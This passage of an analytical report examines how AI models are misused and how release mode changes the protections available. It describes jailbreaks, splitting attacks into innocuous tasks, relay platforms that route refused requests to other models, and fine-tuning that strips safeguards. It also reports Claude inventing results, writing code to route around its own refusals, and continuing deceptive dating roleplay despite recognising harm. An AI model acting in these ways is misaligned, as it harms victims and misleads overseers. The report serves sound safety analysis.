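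Most individual cases in other records appear to involve ordinary services such as ChatGPT. French investigators alleged that a man was planning an attack in Paris and had used ChatGPT to research explosives, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*. He denied planning an attack and said he had been curious. In the database's *Incident 1490*, a teenager allegedly consulted ChatGPT before trying to stab an officer. GNET lists three more cases from 2025: an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland, and a man arrested for throwing a bomb onto subway tracks in New York, who said he had "used AI" to help make it. GNET says it is difficult to determine what AI contributed to any of them.

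The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) attributes deaths to extremists who circumvented chatbots' safety filters. It adds little evidence that stripped models were used, because the extremists could have used jailbreak prompts instead and an AI system wrote the summary.

The closest thing to a terrorist case involving a stripped model is an unconfirmed claim in a chat room. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found an Islamic State supporter who said he had used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a crime forum, Alice's researchers saw someone ask how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Weidmann's tool. WXXI News, which reports both, calls the evidence anecdotal. Neither case confirms misuse, but they show that people with bad intentions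 know these models exist.

### CopyCop's private models

The best-documented case of misuse on private machines is CopyCop, a covert Russian propaganda network that runs fake news websites and created more than 300 of them between January and September 2025. According to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, the network very likely writes many of its articles with uncensored models on its own servers. The report also concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the sites with support from Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

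Several pieces of evidence support this. Dougan spoke at a Moscow round table about an uncensored version of Meta's Llama and about asking the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train on. In a French television interview, he showed a script that used software for running models privately. A login page for a privately run model appeared on a website linked to him. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU paid for the servers.

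Recorded Future is less certain about which model the network used. It names two uncensored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, partly because they were the most popular models that fit Dougan's description.

Some articles that CopyCop generated with its private models went online with the model's own remarks still in them, including a note about its knowledge cutoff. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and that this probably made such slips harder to avoid. If so, stripping made the model less useful in a real operation. But an 8-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes even with its safeguards intact, so the model's size may explain the slips just as well.

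Durable values probably would not have stopped the network. It mainly used AI to rewrite ordinary news stories with a pro-Russian slant, which many models will do when asked. Dougan complained more about Western bias than about refusals, and he wanted to train a model "from the Russian perspective". A model whose outlook resisted retraining might have frustrated him more than one with permanent refusals. But a group funded by a state intelligence service could still have paid for extra training or switched to another model.

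### Why so few cases come to light

The small number of recorded cases could mean that little misuse happens or that nobody sees it. A service provider can search its logs for suspicious requests, while the developer of an open model has no logs to search. The number of cases on record is roughly

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone identifies the model

The records can't show whether misuse more often involves monitored services or private copies, because nobody knows how often investigators identify the model in each kind of case. Suppose, with invented figures, that they identify it in 60 per cent of cases involving a monitored service but only 2 per cent of those involving a private copy. Thirty recorded cases of the first kind would then represent 50 actual cases, and so would a single recorded case of the second.

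The chance of identifying a model also depends on the crime. After a deadly attack, police usually search the suspect's devices, and an investigator could hardly miss a downloaded model, which is a file of several gigabytes. If stripped models were common in such attacks, some should appear in court records within a few years. In a fraud, police may never find the computer, and the victim of a network attack sees the intrusion but not the model used in it. CopyCop was unusually visible because propaganda has to be public and its alleged operator talked about his methods on television, and a quieter group would probably have gone unnoticed.

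A third possible reason for the short list is that people seldom need a stripped model. The UK and US institutes found that Kimi K3 attempted cyber attacks as released, and in the benchmark, claiming to do research was often enough to get models to comply. If so, misuse of open models could be common even if misuse of stripped ones is rare, and making refusals durable would prevent very little misuse until models refused more reliably.

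Researchers have occasionally observed requests directly. AI Forensics monitored requests to image tools on Hugging Face, including some it had set up itself, for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). It found that 73 per cent of requests were sexual, and that 83 per cent of those, or about 61 per cent of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. In 6.7 per cent, the target was a minor. These were image generators on a public website, so the figures can't be applied to language models on private computers, but they make it hard to assume that people behave well whenever nobody is recording them.

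Undetected misuse seems a more convincing explanation for the shortage of recorded cases of fraud, harassment and sexual abuse, where many people have a motive and few get caught. Terrorist attacks are rare and closely investigated, so the shortage of cases there is better evidence that stripped models have not yet mattered much.

### Efficiency or new powers

Sceptics argue that even widespread use of AI by terrorists would change less than people fear. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with extremists relying on commercial models and open-source tools as these become part of everyday software. In a Hudson Institute essay on Islamic State and AI, Broekaret and Clarke find that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but only moderately worsens likelier activities, such as producing propaganda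 or planning operations. They add that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects.

Past cases partly support the sceptics. Terrorists have usually chosen cheap, reliable and familiar weapons, and they could already research targets and translate propaganda without a language model. Similarly, CopyCop spread into new languages, but Recorded Future saw only marginal improvements in its methods. However, stripped models are free, easy to run and hard to monitor, so a preference for cheap and simple tools is no longer a reason to expect terrorists to avoid them.

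If a stripped model mainly saves time, attackers who lose access to it can still plan an attack, but more slowly. Losing access matters most for someone who would give up without the model, and for that person encouragement may be as important as information. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, an American counter-terrorism research centre, described stripped models that responded to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, and worried about their effect on a person with no other social ties.

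Counting refusals would miss this danger. A model that had lost its refusals but kept some concern for people might answer the question and still try to talk the user out of the plan. The character experiments did not test for this, and the helpful-only models that agreed with deluded users give some reason to doubt that a model would do it without deliberate training.

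## Records from controlled services, and how release mode changes the balance

Providers that keep a model's weights on their own servers can usually inspect requests, close accounts and improve their defences, and some publish part of what they find.

The records describe cases in which nobody had altered the model's weights. They are therefore evidence about how a model's values hold up when a user lies to it, splits up the work or takes a refused request to another model.

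### Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage and dating fraud to software for guided rockets. In five cases, scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, after getting around controls meant to keep out users in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic does not claim the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

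In one case from May 2026, a user wanted help writing a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain and fever. The project would have given the virus new properties that could make it more dangerous, although similar research can lead to vaccines. The application described civilian researchers, but they planned to work at a military institute. Anthropic's biological classifier, a filter separate from the model's own refusals, blocked every exchange related to the request. The case is good evidence for access controls but little evidence about Claude's values, because Anthropic does not report what the model would have done without the filter.

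In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a highly dangerous form of bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mainly clerical support with data analysis and study design.

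In the bird flu case, access controls limited the capabilities available to the researcher. The weaker models' values evidently did not stop them from helping for weeks, but they could do less. How much this achieved depends on what else the researcher could have used. Sonnet 4 was about a year old by then. If open-weight models trail the best ones by 3 to 12 months, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, the researcher could probably have downloaded one as capable.

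The classifier allowed most of the work in the other three cases. Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were specialists whose projects could have led to medicines as well as to harm.

### The relay platform

When Anthropic investigated the chikungunya request, it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform sent their traffic through American infrastructure and used a service with zero data retention, which does not store the content of requests, so Anthropic could see little of what the scientists asked. When Claude would have refused a sensitive request, the platform could pass it to a competitor's model.

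Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

The operator then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models from the start. Before launch, the developer tested the change with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any reached Claude. The developer had described the task as reducing excessive refusals, so Claude's values did not stop it from writing much of the code for this way around its own refusals.

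The cost argument predicted that people would turn to another model if that was cheaper than removing a model's values, and the relay platform did so automatically. If r₁ is the share of harmful requests that the first model refuses, and r₂ is the share of the redirected requests that the second model refuses, then

share of requests that get no help = r₁ × r₂

Suppose the first model refuses 90 per cent of the requests it receives and the second refuses 30 per cent. Only 27 per cent of requests then get no help from either model. Raising the first model's refusal rate to 99 per cent increases this to about 30 per cent, while raising the second model's rate to 90 per cent increases it to 81 per cent. These figures are invented, and they don't account for the possibility that the second model gives worse help. But they show why one company gains little by perfecting its refusals while a capable,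 permissive model is available elsewhere.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

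The group's members told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They did not change any weights or try to remove Claude's values, so making those values harder to remove would not have helped. Values that made the model more suspicious might have helped, but they would also have hindered the many security firms that really do test their clients' defences.

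Claude's mistakes hindered the group. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The scale and persistence of the attack eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers. Monitoring detected misuse that the model's values had not prevented, because monitoring covered many tasks together while the model processed them one at a time. If GTG-1002 had used a private copy of an equally capable model, no provider would have been able to notice the attack.

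### Detection, bans and learning

GTG-1002 was one of many cyber cases. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that how well users coordinated AI systems, rather than their technical skill, now separated high-risk from low-risk users. It used the results to update its classifiers. The developer of an open-weight model could learn from the same findings but could apply them only to its next model.

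The 2026 report also gives a rough idea of how Claude's refusals perform in practice. It describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts to build spyware aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller pieces across later sessions.

Bans and identity checks also have limits. One activist used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, to attack European political organisations for a month. The requests appeared to come from the keys' owners, so a check on the customer's identity would have found nothing wrong. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system still works because it runs on local models.

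Providers can't count the misuse they fail to detect. If a company bans more accounts than it did the year before, misuse may have risen or its detection may have improved. Anthropic also selected unusual cases for the 2026 report, so those cases can't show how common misuse is or how often a refusal made someone give up.

Outsiders can confirm only some of the claims. The GTG-1002 report contains no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other investigators could check. The 2026 report includes such traces for several cyber and fraud cases, and Microsoft had separately described one of the methods in its Russian espionage case. But the report omits the institutions, countries and techniques from its biological cases, so outsiders can't easily verify those cases.

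Anthropic also has commercial reasons to present its controls as effective. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public when the report appeared. However, Anthropic disclosed several embarrassing facts, including the relay operator's quick return and Claude's part in writing the routing code, which makes its account of those failures more believable.

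### A monitored service

On an ordinary monitored service, only the provider can change a model's values. The provider can also use every kind of access control, although resellers, stolen keys and zero data retention weaken these controls.

Resistance to fine-tuning adds almost nothing in a controlled service, because users can't fine-tune the model. They can still mislead it, so durability here means resistance to prompts and false stories. The trait-trained model that Jagadeesh and colleagues tested kept more of its good conduct when a prompt told it to be a bad medical adviser. But that prompt openly asked for bad behavior, whereas GTG-1002 gave Claude a respectable-sounding reason to do harmful work.

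### A service that sells fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. Customers can then alter the model's values, but only with training that the provider runs.

This arrangement used to offer little protection. In February 2025, FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* that it had fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers train. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6 per cent for harmfulness. Afterwards, all of them scored over 80 per cent, even though OpenAI and Anthropic screened customers' training data. FAR.AI thought that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped its attacks, but not more sophisticated ones.

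OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it could not start after 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, existing customers have been able to start new training only if they used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. No one can start new training after 6 January 2027, but existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. There is no good evidence that safety was the motive, since OpenAI gives no reason in its notice and a developer in the forum discussion *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* only guesses that the company wants to save money.

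The wider market, though, may be moving toward more fine-tuning access. Anthropic began offering fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon in 2024, according to its *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such services as increasingly common. It also reviews attacks that use only harmless training data, which data screening would be unlikely to catch.

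Tamper-resistant training could be more useful on these services than in a public download. Zloczower and colleagues worry about attackers who can train for as long as they like, but on a service the provider decides how much training a customer can buy. The provider can also test the altered model before the customer uses it, and an attacker can't start again in private after a failed attempt. A defence that resists only short or diluted attacks, like the tuned version of Booster that Hossain and colleagues tested, could therefore still be useful. The provider would still need to filter the model's answers, because none of these defences has proved reliable.

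### Vetted access

A provider can also reserve its strongest models, or looser restrictions on them, for users it has vetted. Anthropic restricts a wide range of biological questions on the publicly available Claude Fable 5 and does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the public version would refuse advanced cyber requests and that the company planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

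Anthropic concludes from its biological cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. A classifier can't reliably tell why a specialist wants an answer, so the provider needs to know who the user is and where they work. It also has to keep some record of what the user does, which zero data retention prevents.

Vetting has its own weaknesses. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so a check that only confirmed the laboratory was real might have let that person in. Criminals also target organisations that have special access. One Russian-speaking group stole API keys from an AI company and attacked roughly thirty others in about four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed, according to Anthropic.

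Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models among the cases it reported. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because Fable 5 was new and few people could use Mythos.

Under vetted access, only the provider can alter the model's values, so resistance to fine-tuning again adds little. Good judgement by the model could matter more than on a public service, because vetted users face fewer filters. If a criminal took over a biologist's account, the model might detect that the requests no longer fitted the biologist's project. But it must also answer unusual and alarming questions from real specialists, since vetted access exists to help them.

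### Public downloads

Once people have downloaded a model, the only remaining protections are its values and any removal of hazardous knowledge, and anyone with the skill can alter its values. Thousands of models with their refusals stripped out are already in circulation, so ordinary refusals add little protection against anyone willing to look for such a model.

More capable AI may also weaken knowledge removal. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI systems may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out during training. Someone could use one model to find and organise the missing material, then train another model on it. That would make the material easier to gather than O'Brien and colleagues hope.

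Developers could also publish most of a model's weights but protect the rest. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies models in which users can train most of the weights, while the provider protects a small safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. This would allow more customisation than a closed service and might preserve the model's refusals.

The study covers an attacker with one processor and about 100 harmful examples. It excludes anyone who bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected part, on the grounds that this takes substantially more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. The protection may stop an amateur working alone, but only until someone better equipped removes the protected part and shares the modified model.

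### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a private model's weights can alter its values as freely as someone who downloads an open model. The provider's classifiers, monitoring and bans do not affect the stolen copy, so the provider has to prevent the theft. Anthropic lists the security of its weights among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in its risk assessments.

Durable values would raise a thief's costs, because the thief would have to remove them as well as steal the model. Suppose removal costs $50,000. For a criminal syndicate that spends $1 million on the theft, removal adds 5 per cent, which would hardly deter it. For an employee who can copy the weights for $1,000, removal raises the total to $51,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the cost argument's conclusion that removal costs matter most for insiders with little money, provided they can't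 take a helpful-only version instead.

A competitor can also use distillation to copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of using fake accounts to do this to Claude. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. It also reports that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, but dangerous abilities in biology and computer security can, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

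Making Claude's values harder to train away would not solve this, because the copying laboratory leaves Claude unchanged and chooses what its own model learns. Better refusals and filters can make copying harder. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. As with the relay platform, safeguards on the strongest model moved the problem to more permissive models.

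### Durable values as a backup

The best case for durable values is as a backup. A provider's controls will sometimes fail, because a user deceives them or because the weights leak, and a model that still cared about the consequences could then refuse to help. For a deceived service, the chance that a harmful request succeeds is

P(controls fail) × P(values fail, given that the controls failed)

The model's own refusals are a valuable backup only if the model can spot harm that the other safeguards miss. Suppose the controls miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If the model refuses half of those, 5 per cent get through. But if the convincing false stories that get past the controls also get past the model nine times out of ten, 9 per cent get through.

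The evidence so far is discouraging. GTG-1002 deceived Claude with a false story for long enough to launch its campaign, and monitoring exposed the group. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of dating apps in which Claude had played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users over two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, including when users mentioned serious illness or distress, but Claude continued in character.

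In the dating case, Claude sometimes had enough information to recognise the deception, so training it to act on that information might have prevented some of the harm without new monitoring. A model can also respond during a conversation, whereas an investigator may not find the misuse until weeks later. Published cases understate how often values prevent misuse, because people who give up after a refusal seldom appear in misuse reports.

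If weights leak, durable values could delay misuse, giving the developer time to warn people and defenders time to fix the weaknesses that the stolen model might find. The delay would need to last weeks or months to help much, and most of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested began to fail much sooner. Those models were small, and a large one would need far more hardware to retrain, but a thief who could run a large model could probably get that hardware.

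Developers can justify a backup that seldom works if it takes few resources. Trait training of the kind Jagadeesh and colleagues used seems to take so few that a provider could add it without giving up any other protection. TAR would be much harder to justify on a service where customers can't alter the weights.

The table compares the four protections under each release mode. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above and in the earlier experiments.

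| Release mode | Durable values | Knowledge removal | Capability limits | Access controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | Users can't train them away but can deceive the model | Effective for separable facts, but hinders legitimate specialists | The provider can restrict or withdraw a model at any time | All available, but resellers, stolen keys and unstored requests weaken them |
| Service that sells fine-tuning | Customers can alter them, but resistance to short attacks could help | Customers may restore some knowledge, though the provider can screen their data | The provider chooses which models customers can train | Data screening, tests of the altered model, answer filters and bans |
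| Vetted access | Could help if a trusted user turns malicious or loses control of an account | Often defeats the purpose, because specialists need the knowledge | The strongest models go to few people | Strongest, with identity checks and stored records |
| Public download | Anyone can alter them, usually at low cost | Harder to undo than refusals, especially in biology | Work only before release | None on private copies |
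| Stolen weights | May delay an insider with little money, but probably not a state or syndicate | Helps only if the developer removed the knowledge from the stolen version | The thief bypasses them | Security can prevent the theft, but nothing controls the stolen copy |
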